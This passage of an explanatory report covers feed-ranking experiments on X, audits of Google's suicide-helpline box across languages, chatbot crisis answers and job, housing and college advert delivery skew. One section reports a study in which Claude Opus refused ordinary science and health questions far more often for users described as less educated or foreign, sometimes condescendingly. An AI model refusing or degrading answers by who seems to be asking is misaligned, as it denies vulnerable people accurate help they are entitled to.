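The researchers also looked at what participants would have seen in the chronological feed at the end of the experiment. This feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. There had been no such difference before the experiment. The accounts people followed after switching to the algorithm had therefore made even their chronological feed more conservative.

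No one in the experiment switched the algorithmic feed on and then off again, so the experiment did not directly test whether opinions change back. The people who began on the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence, or have reacted differently to being told to switch. They were slightly older, more often white and university-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

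If the explanation is right, a null result from switching an algorithm off, as in the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook, is weak evidence that switching it on had no effect. In that experiment, Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people leave an algorithm that may have influenced their connections for years. Gauthier's team also found no effect from that kind of switch, and neither study found that changing to or from a chronological feed affected affective polarisation.

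The explanation also fits experiments in which people stop using Facebook, which removes both the algorithm and the accounts they follow. A 2018 experiment reduced political polarisation. Another in 2020 seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

X and Facebook may also differ for other reasons. About half of the posts in the X feeds were political, a far larger share than on Facebook. X's algorithm favoured one political side, and its effects may depend on who owns the company. Meta's emergency changes could also have mattered. Nobody has yet run an equivalent experiment on Facebook that switches the algorithm on, so it isn't clear how much of the difference each reason explains.

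### A tilt in one direction

X's algorithm showed both sides more conservative material, whereas a filter bubble would have shown each side more of its own. Compared with a chronological feed, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. An audit with artificial accounts found a similar tilt on X in late 2024.

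These two patterns can have opposite effects on public opinion. Suppose liberals average −1 on a political scale and conservatives average +1, with equal numbers of each:

| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −1.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Filter bubble | −1.1 | +1.1 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Same tilt for everyone | −0.9 | +1.1 | 2.0 | +0.1 |

A feed tilted towards one side moves the average opinion without widening the gap between people, whereas a filter bubble drives them apart and leaves the average unchanged. A study that measures only polarisation would therefore miss the effect of the tilt. The harm is that whoever controls the ranking can shift a whole population's opinions in one direction, deliberately or not. In a close election, a small shift could matter more than a slightly larger gap between the parties.

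If Democrats did not move, X's algorithm both made the average opinion more conservative and widened the gap between the parties on some issues.

Showing people more posts from the other side might help with a filter bubble, but it would not correct a bias that affects everyone. To detect that kind of bias, researchers also need to compare accounts with a feed that doesn't use the algorithm, because comparing only liberal and conservative accounts can miss a bias that both share.

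### Sample size and length of exposure

A null result means little if a study was too small to find a plausible effect. For two groups of n people each, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n) SD

Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many people. Applying the formula to three of these experiments gives the following:

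| Experiment | People per group | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | about 360 | 0.21 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | about 600 | 0.16 SD |
| Nyhan and colleagues | about 11,700 | 0.04 SD |

These figures are too pessimistic, because researchers can get more precise estimates by adjusting for each person's answers from before the experiment. Nyhan and colleagues report that they could detect a change of 0.019 SD in affective polarisation within their sample. Even so, the smaller experiments could reliably detect only effects several times as large as the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues measured. A significant estimate from a small study is also more likely to be too large, because a smaller estimate would not have reached significance. The 0.12 SD shift on X could therefore be an overestimate, and it needs replication.

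Large samples do not make up for short exposure. Even the longest of these experiments lasted only six months, and many people have used these platforms for a decade or more. Small effects could add up over that time, or fade as people get used to a new feed. Stray and colleagues argue that users usually adjust to a change of algorithm within about three months, so their experiment probably measured a stable effect.

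It still covered only desktop feeds, while most people use social media on their phones. An experiment on a few thousand users also leaves everybody else's posts unchanged. If a platform stopped rewarding outrage for all its users, politicians and journalists might write differently, and experiments on individual feeds can't measure that. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effects depended on how long people had been on Facebook, but they call for experiments that run longer and that include new users, whose connections no algorithm has yet influenced.

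## Unequal display of crisis and health information

Since 2010, Google has shown a box with a helpline number and other sources of support above the results of some searches about suicide. The box is easy for software to detect, so researchers have used it to test whether people with the same need get the same information. In those tests, searches in English were far more likely to show the box than searches in several other languages. This difference is personalisation by language and location rather than a filter bubble, because it doesn't depend on what a person has clicked before.

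### How a search engine decides to show help

Before a company can show a helpline, its software has to recognise that a query may signal a crisis. This is harder when people use slang, describe their feelings indirectly or write in a language for which the company has little data. The company also has to find a helpline and check that it is legitimate, qualified and able to handle more calls, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Suicide prevention content in multiple languages on major platforms*, and many helplines rely on volunteers. If no helpline box appears, the software may not have recognised the query, the company may have had no suitable helpline, or it may not have launched the feature in that country.

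Research on recognising suicide risk is scarce in many languages. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) presents the first known classifier for helpline calls in Levantine Arabic. It also notes that the Sahar helpline offers support in Hebrew and Arabic, but the published analysis of its chats used only the Hebrew ones.

A company can still show the box when it is unsure. Suppose p is the probability that a searcher is in danger, B is the benefit of the box to someone who is, and C is its cost to someone who isn't. Showing the box is worthwhile if

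p · B > (1 − p) · C, or p > C / (B + C)

If B is 1,000 times C, the company should show the box whenever the probability exceeds about 0.1%. Uncertainty about a phrase in Telugu, a language of southern India, would then be a poor reason to leave the box out. However, unnecessary boxes can upset people, raise privacy concerns and take up advertising space.

### Three studies in 2017

Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2019), in *Equal access to online information?*, measured how often the box appeared in about 1.6 million automated searches. They rented servers in each country so that the searches came from local internet addresses. The software picked queries at random from three lists: high-risk searches, such as questions about methods; searches for help with suicidal thoughts; and unrelated words, which never triggered the box.

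The first study ran for ten days in January 2017. For high-risk searches, the box appeared about 94% of the time in the United States and 23% in Germany. For help-seeking searches, the rates were 34% and 8%.

In July the team extended the test to 11 countries, using one main language in each. The box appeared for 92% of high-risk searches in Australia, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States, compared with 36% in Japan, 22% in Germany, 20% in Brazil and South Korea, and 11% in India. It never appeared in Canada or Singapore.

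The third study compared languages within one country. On servers in Mumbai, the box appeared for 91% of high-risk searches in English, 10% in Hindi and none in Telugu. Location can't explain the difference, because all the servers were in the same city. Translation might explain some of it, because a phrase can signal a crisis more clearly in one language than in another. But native speakers and local suicide experts helped translate the lists, and poor translation is unlikely to explain why none of the high-risk Telugu phrases produced a box.

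Language also explains why the box never appeared in Singapore in the second study, which searched there only in Mandarin. When the third study searched there in English, the box appeared 92% of the time. The box also never appeared in Canada, even though the searches there were in English, probably because Google had not launched it there. Canada was not among the 14 countries where Google offered the box in 2010, but by 2021 it appeared there for nearly all high-risk searches in both English and French.

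### Search history and random assignment

The 2017 software started every search without cookies or browsing history, so those studies can't show whether Google treats people differently because of their past searches. The same team had tested this in Germany in February 2015. In *Abyss or Shelter?*, Haim, Arendt and Scherr gave 1,200 simulated users a week of searches that were high-risk, help-seeking or unrelated to suicide. Half the users also clicked the top result each time. All 1,200 then made the same two neutral searches about suicide.

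The 1,200 users saw almost identical results, whatever they had searched for before. Only 12 different links appeared across all users for one search and 15 for the other. This is good evidence against Pariser's mechanism in this case, though the search histories covered only a week.

According to the paper, 86 simulated users saw the helpline box in every search and the others never saw it. Neither the first query nor the time of day explained who got it. Haim and colleagues thought random assignment was the most likely explanation, which would fit an A/B test that stored each user's group in a cookie. If so, a person in the group not shown the box could have searched many times without seeing a helpline.

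### How an extra word can remove the box

Two follow-up studies found that small changes to a query could make the box disappear. For *Investigating Google's suicide-prevention efforts in celebrity suicides using agent-based testing*, Arendt, Haim and Scherr made 137,937 searches in German in April 2019 from connections in Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Belgium. The searches included seven well-known people who had died by suicide, because news of such deaths can lead to imitation.

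The box never appeared in 55,307 searches for these celebrities, even when the query combined the name with a German word for suicide. The word alone triggered the box about half the time in Germany and Switzerland. The box's absence from searches for a name alone is unsurprising, since most people who look up a celebrity are presumably just curious.

Arendt and colleagues concluded that Google probably used a list of exact phrases to decide when to show the box. This can explain why adding a name removed the box, but not why the same single word triggered it in only half of the searches from one country. Google might still have been assigning visitors at random. The team also used two commercial services to route its searches through each country, and Google may have treated their connections differently.

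The study also isolated the effect of location by keeping the language constant. High-risk searches triggered the box 22% of the time in Germany and 17% in Switzerland, but never in Austria or Belgium. A technical fault provided an accidental check when one "Belgian" server briefly went back to its real location in Frankfurt and the box began to appear.

In the other follow-up, *How search engines may help reduce drug-related suicides*, Haim, Scherr and Arendt made 215,999 searches in the United States in late 2019. The box appeared for 99.7% of high-risk searches, but for only 24.6% when the query also named a drug. Adding an unrelated everyday word instead reduced the rate to 52.4%. Much of the drop therefore came from having any extra word in the query.

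The rate still varied by drug, staying at 91% for one and falling to zero for an opioid responsible for many recent overdose deaths. Someone who names a drug may have a more specific plan than someone who searches in general terms, so the box may have been missing for some of the people in greatest danger.

### The 2021 re-test

In *Algorithms without frontiers?*, Scherr, Arendt and Haim repeated the test in March and early April 2021 with another 1.6 million searches, this time in 17 countries and 16 languages. The table compares the results with those from July 2017.

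| Country and language | High-risk, 2017 | High-risk, 2021 | Help-seeking, 2017 | Help-seeking, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 92% | 100% | 61% | 68% |
| United States, Spanish | not tested | 94% | not tested | 25% |
| Canada, English | 0% | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| Germany, German | 22% | 90% | 13% | 76% |
| Japan, Japanese | 36% | 92% | 0% | 34% |
| South Korea, Korean | 20% | 92% | 0% | 54% |
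| Brazil, Portuguese | 20% | 27% | 0% | 41% |
| India, English | 91% | 100% | 57% | 68% |
| India, Hindi | 10% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| India, Telugu | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Singapore, English | 92% | 100% | 47% | 69% |
| Singapore, Mandarin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gap had nearly closed for high-risk searches in German, Japanese and Korean, which shows that low rates in other languages are not inevitable. In India and Singapore, people who searched in English were still far better served than those who searched in Hindi, Telugu or Mandarin. Spanish speakers in the United States were almost as likely as English speakers to see the box after a high-risk search, but much less likely to see it when they searched for help.

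The box never appeared in South Africa or Bahrain, even for English searches. It was also missing for Swedish searches in Sweden, although in 2010 Google had listed Sweden as one of the first countries to get the box.

Some of the 2021 figures may depend on the week of testing. For help-seeking searches in English, the rate in Canada, India and Singapore was 68–69% in mid-March but 36–37% in early April, while the American rate stayed at 68%. Google may therefore have changed the system between the tests, although Scherr and colleagues interpret the April figures as an advantage for the United States.

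Since 2021, Google has added 988, the new three-digit American crisis line, to the box and then announced pre-written messages to make it easier to ask someone for help, according to FOX 5 DC's *Google to add pre-written text prompts to suicide-related search results*. The 2021 rates are the best large-scale evidence on the language gap, but they may therefore not describe Google in 2026.

### Other search engines and social networks

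Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues, in *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries*, compared Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in March 2021. They ran ten English and ten Spanish queries on each search engine from the United States and read the first 20 results of each search. Helpline information appeared in 16 of the 30 English searches (53%) and 4 of the 30 Spanish ones (13%).

| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo |
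|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that showed helpline information | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Results that encouraged suicide or discussed ways to do it | 7% | 22% | 19% |

DuckDuckGo, the one that says it does not personalise, showed a helpline least often.

Spanish speakers were worse off on another measure, but their queries led to fewer harmful pages than English ones, by 18 percentage points on Bing and 15 on DuckDuckGo. Borge and colleagues suggest this may be because there are fewer such pages in Spanish.

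At most four of the ten Spanish queries triggered a helpline on Google, while the other team found a rate of 94% for high-risk Spanish searches in the same month. The difference probably comes from the choice of queries. The Stanford list named specific methods more often and included queries typical of young people who later went to hospital with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. One of these expressed despair without mentioning suicide and never triggered a helpline in either language. A display rate applies only to the queries tested, so it may overstate how often people in a crisis see help.

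In a smaller comparison, the Stanford Internet Observatory tested three phrases in nine languages on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Google showed support messages most often, and YouTube, which Google owns, showed them least often. Phrases in Russian and Arabic brought up the fewest messages. One Spanish word triggered a support message in Spain but not in Mexico, Argentina or the United States. The US national helpline already answered calls in Spanish, and two other Spanish phrases brought up its number, so a missing helpline can't explain the American result.

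### Whether the box helps people

All these studies measured what appeared on a screen, not whether anyone called a helpline or survived because of it. Google reported that calls to the American helpline rose by 9% in the months after it introduced the box, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the rise the box caused.

*Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Yom-Tov) analysed ten months of real Google and Bing searches by people in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Britain and the United States. According to a summary by Haim and colleagues, displaying a helpline notice did not lead to more searches for prevention information. The study was correlational, however, and someone who calls the number in the notice has no need to search again.

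*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* reports a randomised trial of adverts for people who searched for suicide-related terms. Many people engaged with the advert even though a helpline box was probably above it, and many called the national helpline from the page it led to. A box may therefore reach only some of the people who would accept help. Scherr and colleagues cite research showing that callers tend to become less suicidal during a helpline call. We can reasonably count a missing box as a lost opportunity, but we can't work out from the display rates how many deaths a box might have prevented.

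### Crisis and health information from AI systems

Chatbots have differed even more than search engines in how often they offer a helpline. In January 2025, *The Goldilocks Zone* reported how five tools answered 30 suicide-related queries. Google's Gemini gave a helpline number in 29 answers and Microsoft's Copilot in seven. ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-4 never gave one. However, ChatGPT offered supportive words in 29 answers, while Gemini did so in six. Companies have since replaced these models.

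In a newer audit, *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) examined the sources that AI systems cite when answering questions about mental health. In June and July 2026, they queried ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview without logging in. They asked three of their questions, including one about crisis resources, in seven languages. Answers in English cited 12.3 sources on average, compared with 9.2 for answers in other languages.

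Most of the gap came from two of the systems. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers cited none. Google's AI Overview cited no sources for 30% of the Hindi queries. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language, so the shortage of health pages in some languages can't fully explain the gap.

The number of citations is a weak measure of quality. One Hindi question about diagnosing depression brought up tickets for the musical *Hamilton*, apparently because doctors use a test called the Hamilton scale. A good source may also be meant for people in another country. Answers in Spanish mostly cited Spanish-language pages from the US government, which may be of little use to someone looking for care in Peru. But all the testers were in the United States, so a person searching from Peru might get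 more local sources. The audit did not check whether the answers were accurate.

### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

A chatbot can also give a worse answer to the same question because of information it has about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested three language models by placing a short invented biography of the user before each question. The users described differed in education, command of English and country. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and another 817 designed to test for common misconceptions.

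One comparison kept the wording and hobbies in each pair of biographies as similar as possible, and changed only the level of education. The table gives the share of science questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
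| Claude Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude Opus did far worse for the less educated Iranian than for anyone else. Neither low education nor Iranian origin alone had nearly as large an effect. GPT-4's performance hardly changed. Llama 3 did worse with every biography than without one, even with that of the educated American, so the extra text itself may have interfered with its answers. In another comparison, with biographies written in dialect or broken English, all three models did worse on the misconception questions when the user seemed less educated.

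Claude lost some of its accuracy by refusing to answer. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. It declined to tell a Russian villager when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle and suggested seeing a doctor, but it answered the same question correctly when no biography was given. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time.

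Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. People who rate answers may prefer ones that match their own mistaken beliefs, and a model trained to avoid misleading people may learn to withhold answers from users who seem likely to misunderstand them. They did not test either explanation.

The experiment was artificial, because few people describe their lives before asking a science question. The biographies were also caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect, and all the questions were in English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in January 2026, but the models date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The risk is still relevant to chatbots that remember their users, because a detail someone mentioned months ago could affect the answer to a medical question today.

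## Who is shown advertisements for jobs, housing and education

An employer can ask a platform to show a job advert to men and women alike and still reach mostly men. This is called delivery skew, and audits since 2019 have found it on Facebook in adverts for jobs, housing and colleges. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that people who don't see an advert rarely know they missed it. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how common the problem is.

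### The auction for each viewing

Each time Facebook has room for an advert, it runs an instant auction among all the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advert's score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score is a rating of the ad's text and image. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta chooses their bid for each user.

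Suppose, leaving aside the quality score, that an employer bids $5 per click for a job advert aimed at both sexes. The platform predicts that 2% of men and 1.6% of women will click, so the advert is worth 10 cents when shown to a man and 8 cents when shown to a woman. If the best rival advert is always worth 9 cents, the job advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman.

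In practice, the values of rival adverts vary. If they are spread evenly between 5 and 15 cents, the job advert wins 50% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women. With equal numbers of men and women online, men account for 62.5% of its views. A predicted click rate that is 20% lower for women therefore reduces women's views by 40%.

Skew can also arise when the platform predicts the same response from everyone, because some groups cost more to reach. If the advert is worth 10 cents for every user, but the best rival advert is worth 9 cents for men and 11 cents for women, again only men see it. The employer could fix this by bidding $6, if it knew about the problem and could afford to.

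Facebook says it ranks adverts this way to try to "show people the ads that are most pertinent to them". For many products that is harmless. When researchers advertised lists of the year's best albums to the same target audience, the people shown the country music list were 80% white, and those shown the hip-hop list were 13% white. The process is more troubling for job and housing adverts, in which American law prohibits discrimination.

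### Names and arrest records

The first well-known study of delivery skew, Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), examined Google adverts for Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. A search for a person's name could bring up an advert with neutral wording ("Looking for…?") or one with a question about whether the person had been arrested.

Sweeney searched for 2,184 full names of real people on two websites that carried Google's adverts. Most of the first names came from earlier research on names given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. In the starkest examples, searches for names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine brought up adverts suggesting an arrest 81–86% of the time on one site and 92–95% on the other. For names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the word "arrest" appeared in 23–29% of searches on one site and 0–60% on the other. Overall,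 on the site with more adverts, searches for names associated with Black people were 25% more likely to bring up an arrest advert, although searches for Dustin, a mostly white name, brought one up at least 81% of the time.

Sweeney paid for access to the company's database to check whether the adverts reflected real arrest records. It had no arrest record for "Latanya Sweeney", whose name triggered an arrest advert, but it had records for three women called Jill whose names triggered neutral adverts.

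Instant Checkmate said it gave Google the same advert texts for groups of last names, not first names. If so, the difference arose after the company submitted its adverts. People may have clicked more often on the version mentioning an arrest when the name sounded Black, and Google's system may have learned to favour it, but a record of which adverts appeared isn't enough to confirm this. The adverts depended on the name searched for, not on who was searching, so the harm fell on the person being looked up, perhaps by an employer or a landlord.

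### High-paying jobs and science careers

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), Datta, Tschantz and Datta built AdFisher, a tool that runs experiments with automated browsers, and used it to change the gender on Google's Ad Settings page. Simulated women saw fewer adverts related to high-paying jobs than simulated men. The adverts came from a career-coaching agency that promised large salaries, not from employers.

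Because the experimenters controlled the simulated users, differences in real men's and women's browsing or work experience can't explain the result. Possible explanations include that the agency asked for men, that other advertisers outbid it for women, or that Google predicted men were more likely to click. Datta and colleagues wrote that they could not tell who was responsible.

In a study published in 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed adverts on Facebook for careers in science and technology, with settings intended to be neutral between men and women. More men than women saw the adverts. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) notes that this happened even though Facebook had more female users and women were more likely to click. The gap therefore can't be explained by a shortage of women or a lack of interest. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded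 that competition from other advertisers made women more expensive to reach, so an advert seeking views as cheaply as possible was shown more often to men.

Ali and colleagues ran one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changed nothing else. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw it at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when they targeted all American users. A small charity or business could therefore reach a different audience from a large company, even with the same advert and targeting.

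### Same audience, different picture

Price should affect all adverts for the same audience in the same way, so it can't explain every difference in who sees them. To isolate the effect of the platform's predictions, Ali and colleagues ran different adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. The adverts then had the same competition and the same mix of people online, so any difference in who saw them had to come from their content.

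The first test used an advert for bodybuilding and another for cosmetics. When both had blank images and no text, and differed only in the website they linked to, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding advert's audience and 40% of the cosmetics advert's. Adding text and a headline changed little, but with pictures added, the bodybuilding advert's audience was over 75% men and the cosmetics advert's was over 90% women.

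The timing suggests that Facebook was not just responding to men clicking on one picture and women on the other. The skew was there from the start, and when the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions reversed within an hour with no significant change in click rates.

In another test, the researchers took five images stereotypically of interest to men and five stereotypically of interest to women, and made them 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the file still contained the image. The ads were targeted at all American adults, but Facebook showed the "male" squares to an audience that was 58% men and the "female" ones to an audience that was 44% men. People couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would respond.

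The team then advertised real vacancies in 11 occupations, with five pictures for each. Facebook doesn't report the race of an advert's viewers, but it reports their region. North Carolina's public voter records list each voter's race, so the researchers uploaded lists of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. They could then count a viewer in Raleigh, for example, as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black.

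| Vacancy | Largest group among those who saw it |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | over 90% men, over 70% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |
| Janitor | over 65% women, over 75% Black |

The figures for cashiers and taxi drivers are for the most skewed adverts, while the other two combine the results for all five pictures. The audiences for housing adverts also differed by race, ranging from 51% to 72% Black depending on the property advertised.

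That spring the US housing department sued Facebook over its advertising system. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that advert delivery created discrimination. The tests with invisible pictures and job adverts are strong evidence that delivery could produce unequal audiences. They don't show how skewed the audience for the average job advert was, since the researchers chose occupations with strong stereotypes.

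### Jobs that need the same qualifications

Facebook could still argue that more men than women are qualified to fell trees. American law lets employers prefer people with qualifications that a job genuinely requires, so an advert that reaches mostly qualified people may be lawful even if most of them are men.

To remove this defence, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of vacancies that called for similar qualifications at employers or in industries with different shares of women:

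| Job | More men | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% women at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% women at jewellers) |

Delivering pizza and delivering groceries require similar qualifications, so a system that responded only to qualifications would show both adverts to about the same share of women. The researchers used neutral wording and pictures, such as a company logo, and ran each pair of adverts three times each on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021.

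On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant gender skew that matched the existing workforce. For example, more women saw the Instacart advert and more men saw the Domino's one. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine showed no significant skew, and the ninth, which had one of the smallest samples, was barely significant. The LinkedIn figures are less precise because the researchers inferred gender from viewers' counties, and LinkedIn did not report the county of 31–43% of viewers. Still, the contrast suggests that a large platform can deliver job adverts without reproducing the workforce's imbalance.

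The advertiser's instructions also affect who sees an advert. In these tests, the team asked Facebook for "conversions", meaning people likely to apply. When the team instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps narrowed, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed a significant skew. An employer who asks for likely applicants may therefore worsen the imbalance without causing all of it. The audit measured only who saw the adverts, so it can't show how many women missed a job as a result.

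### College adverts and race

The same team later applied the method to education. In the United States, 25% of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public ones. Critics have accused for-profit colleges of targeting racial minorities in their marketing, and research has linked these colleges to lower earnings and more loan defaults. The possible harm here is that Black users see more adverts for the worse option, not that they see too few adverts.

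For Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, the researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All offered part-time online degrees, and none was highly selective. Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, ran against Colorado State, where 7% are. The team measured the skew as the difference between two shares:

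D = (Black share of the for-profit advert's viewers) − (Black share of the public advert's viewers)

To check that D was not chance, they divided it by its standard error:

Z = D / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who saw each advert, and p is the Black share of both audiences combined. A Z above 1.64 counted as significant. If 1,500 people see each advert and about half are Black, a difference of three percentage points is just large enough to be significant.

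They again inferred race from location, so a difference could arise because people in one region liked a particular college more. To account for this, they ran every test twice, swapping the regions for Black and white voters the second time. With neutral adverts showing a campus or a logo, the for-profit college's advert reached a higher share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five.

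The colleges' real adverts produced larger gaps. For-profit colleges more often pictured Black students, while public colleges more often pictured white students. When the researchers used such pictures, the skew for Strayer and Colorado State rose from 7 points to 11 in one comparison. They also tested three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The advert for one of these, DeVry, reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

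Imana and colleagues call this racial discrimination, because American law can treat an unequal outcome as discriminatory whatever its cause. The pairing doesn't rule out that Black users were more familiar with the for-profit colleges and so more likely to click. But that familiarity may come from years of targeted marketing, in which case the algorithm perpetuates the effect of that marketing after the college has stopped targeting by race.

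### The American settlement

The first reforms covered advertisers' targeting rather than Facebook's delivery of the adverts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica placed housing adverts on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or postcode. This could not prevent the skew that Ali and colleagues had found, which arose without such targeting.

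In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change delivery itself. The result was the Variance Reduction System, which Meta introduced for housing adverts in 2023 and then extended voluntarily to jobs and credit. It compares two distributions. The eligible ratio E is a group's share of all the adverts that the targeted users saw in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio D is the group's share of viewings of this particular advert. The variance is

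V = ½ × Σ |E − D|, added up over the groups

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of the advert's viewings have gone to men and 60% to women, V is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. One viewing in ten would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratios.

When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the audience closer to the target. It uses a numerical summary of each user to learn which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance, and doesn't receive the individual user's gender or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that, if this works, the effect is the same as using gender and race directly. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes to measure the variance by race.

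The settlement requires that, among housing adverts with at least 1,000 viewings, 91.7% have a variance of at most 10% by gender and 81% have a variance of at most 10% by race. An outside reviewer, which Meta pays and the Department of Justice approves, checks compliance from totals that Meta supplies. The reviewer can't inspect Meta's internal data and runs no test adverts.

Imana and colleagues found several gaps in these terms. The variance is based on viewings rather than people, so an advert that 100 men saw once each and one woman saw 100 times would look balanced. The targets also count every advert equally, whatever its size. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all viewings. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, the terms would allow Meta to meet the target for race while leaving most viewings uncorrected, though the researchers did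 not find that it does this.

### How well Meta's remedy works

The same study includes the first independent test of the system. Advertisers must label housing adverts as such, which switches the system on, so the researchers couldn't run one with it off. Instead, they ran adverts for other things, such as hair care, golf and insurance, each with and without a false "housing" label. The 36 pairs of adverts targeted audiences balanced by race and gender, with a budget of $20 per advert.

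Without the label, the variance by race was over 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender had less room to improve, since it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the label. The researchers had to estimate Meta's target by averaging the results with the system on, which assumes that the system was right on average. They still showed that the system makes very different adverts reach audiences with similar racial proportions, which is most of what the settlement requires.

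The system worked much less well for adverts labelled as jobs or credit, where Meta has no legal target to meet. The researchers tested this with a hair product advert that stereotypically appeals to Black women:

| Label | Black share of viewings |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

This was one advert, run on three audiences, but the difference is large. Job adverts prompted much of the original research, and they may still have many of the same problems.

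With the correction system on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair advert, fewer people in both groups saw it. A housing advert could therefore become fairer without anyone in the disadvantaged group seeing it more often.

Imana and colleagues argue that this cost is avoidable. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. But anti-discrimination rules prevent American advertisers from targeting job, housing or credit adverts by race or gender, so Meta would have to split the budget for them.

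### Public services on Google

Meta's system covers only Meta's own platforms, but the problem also occurs elsewhere. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that used Google Search adverts to promote grants and advice for people starting businesses. Women were under-represented among the state's business owners, and the agency wanted its adverts to reach men and women equally. Between April and November 2024, however, the adverts went disproportionately to users Google labelled male.

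The agency could split its budget between men and women, because this kind of advert falls outside the targeting ban. However, Google sorts users into male, female and unknown, and offers no direct way to target the unknown group, so a campaign aimed only at men and women would leave that group out. Its members are more likely to be non-binary or to have a small online footprint, which is associated with low income.

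Corpus and Koenecke therefore designed a split that included the unknown users and ran it in January and February 2025. The split reduced the skew, and they describe it as a middle ground between ignoring gender and paying more for finer targeting. They also cite a Californian campaign for food benefits that reached too few Spanish speakers. Google's display of crisis helplines had a similar gap.

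The study followed one agency's real campaign, so it can't separate the effect of Google's predictions from the effect of the price of reaching women as clearly as a paired test could. Either cause would make women less likely to hear about the grants, so the distinction hardly mattered to the agency.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with neutral words and pictures. Facebook showed jobs such as mechanic mainly to men and jobs such as teacher mainly to women, and tests in the Netherlands and France gave similar results. Global Witness and women's rights organisations then complained to equality bodies in both countries.

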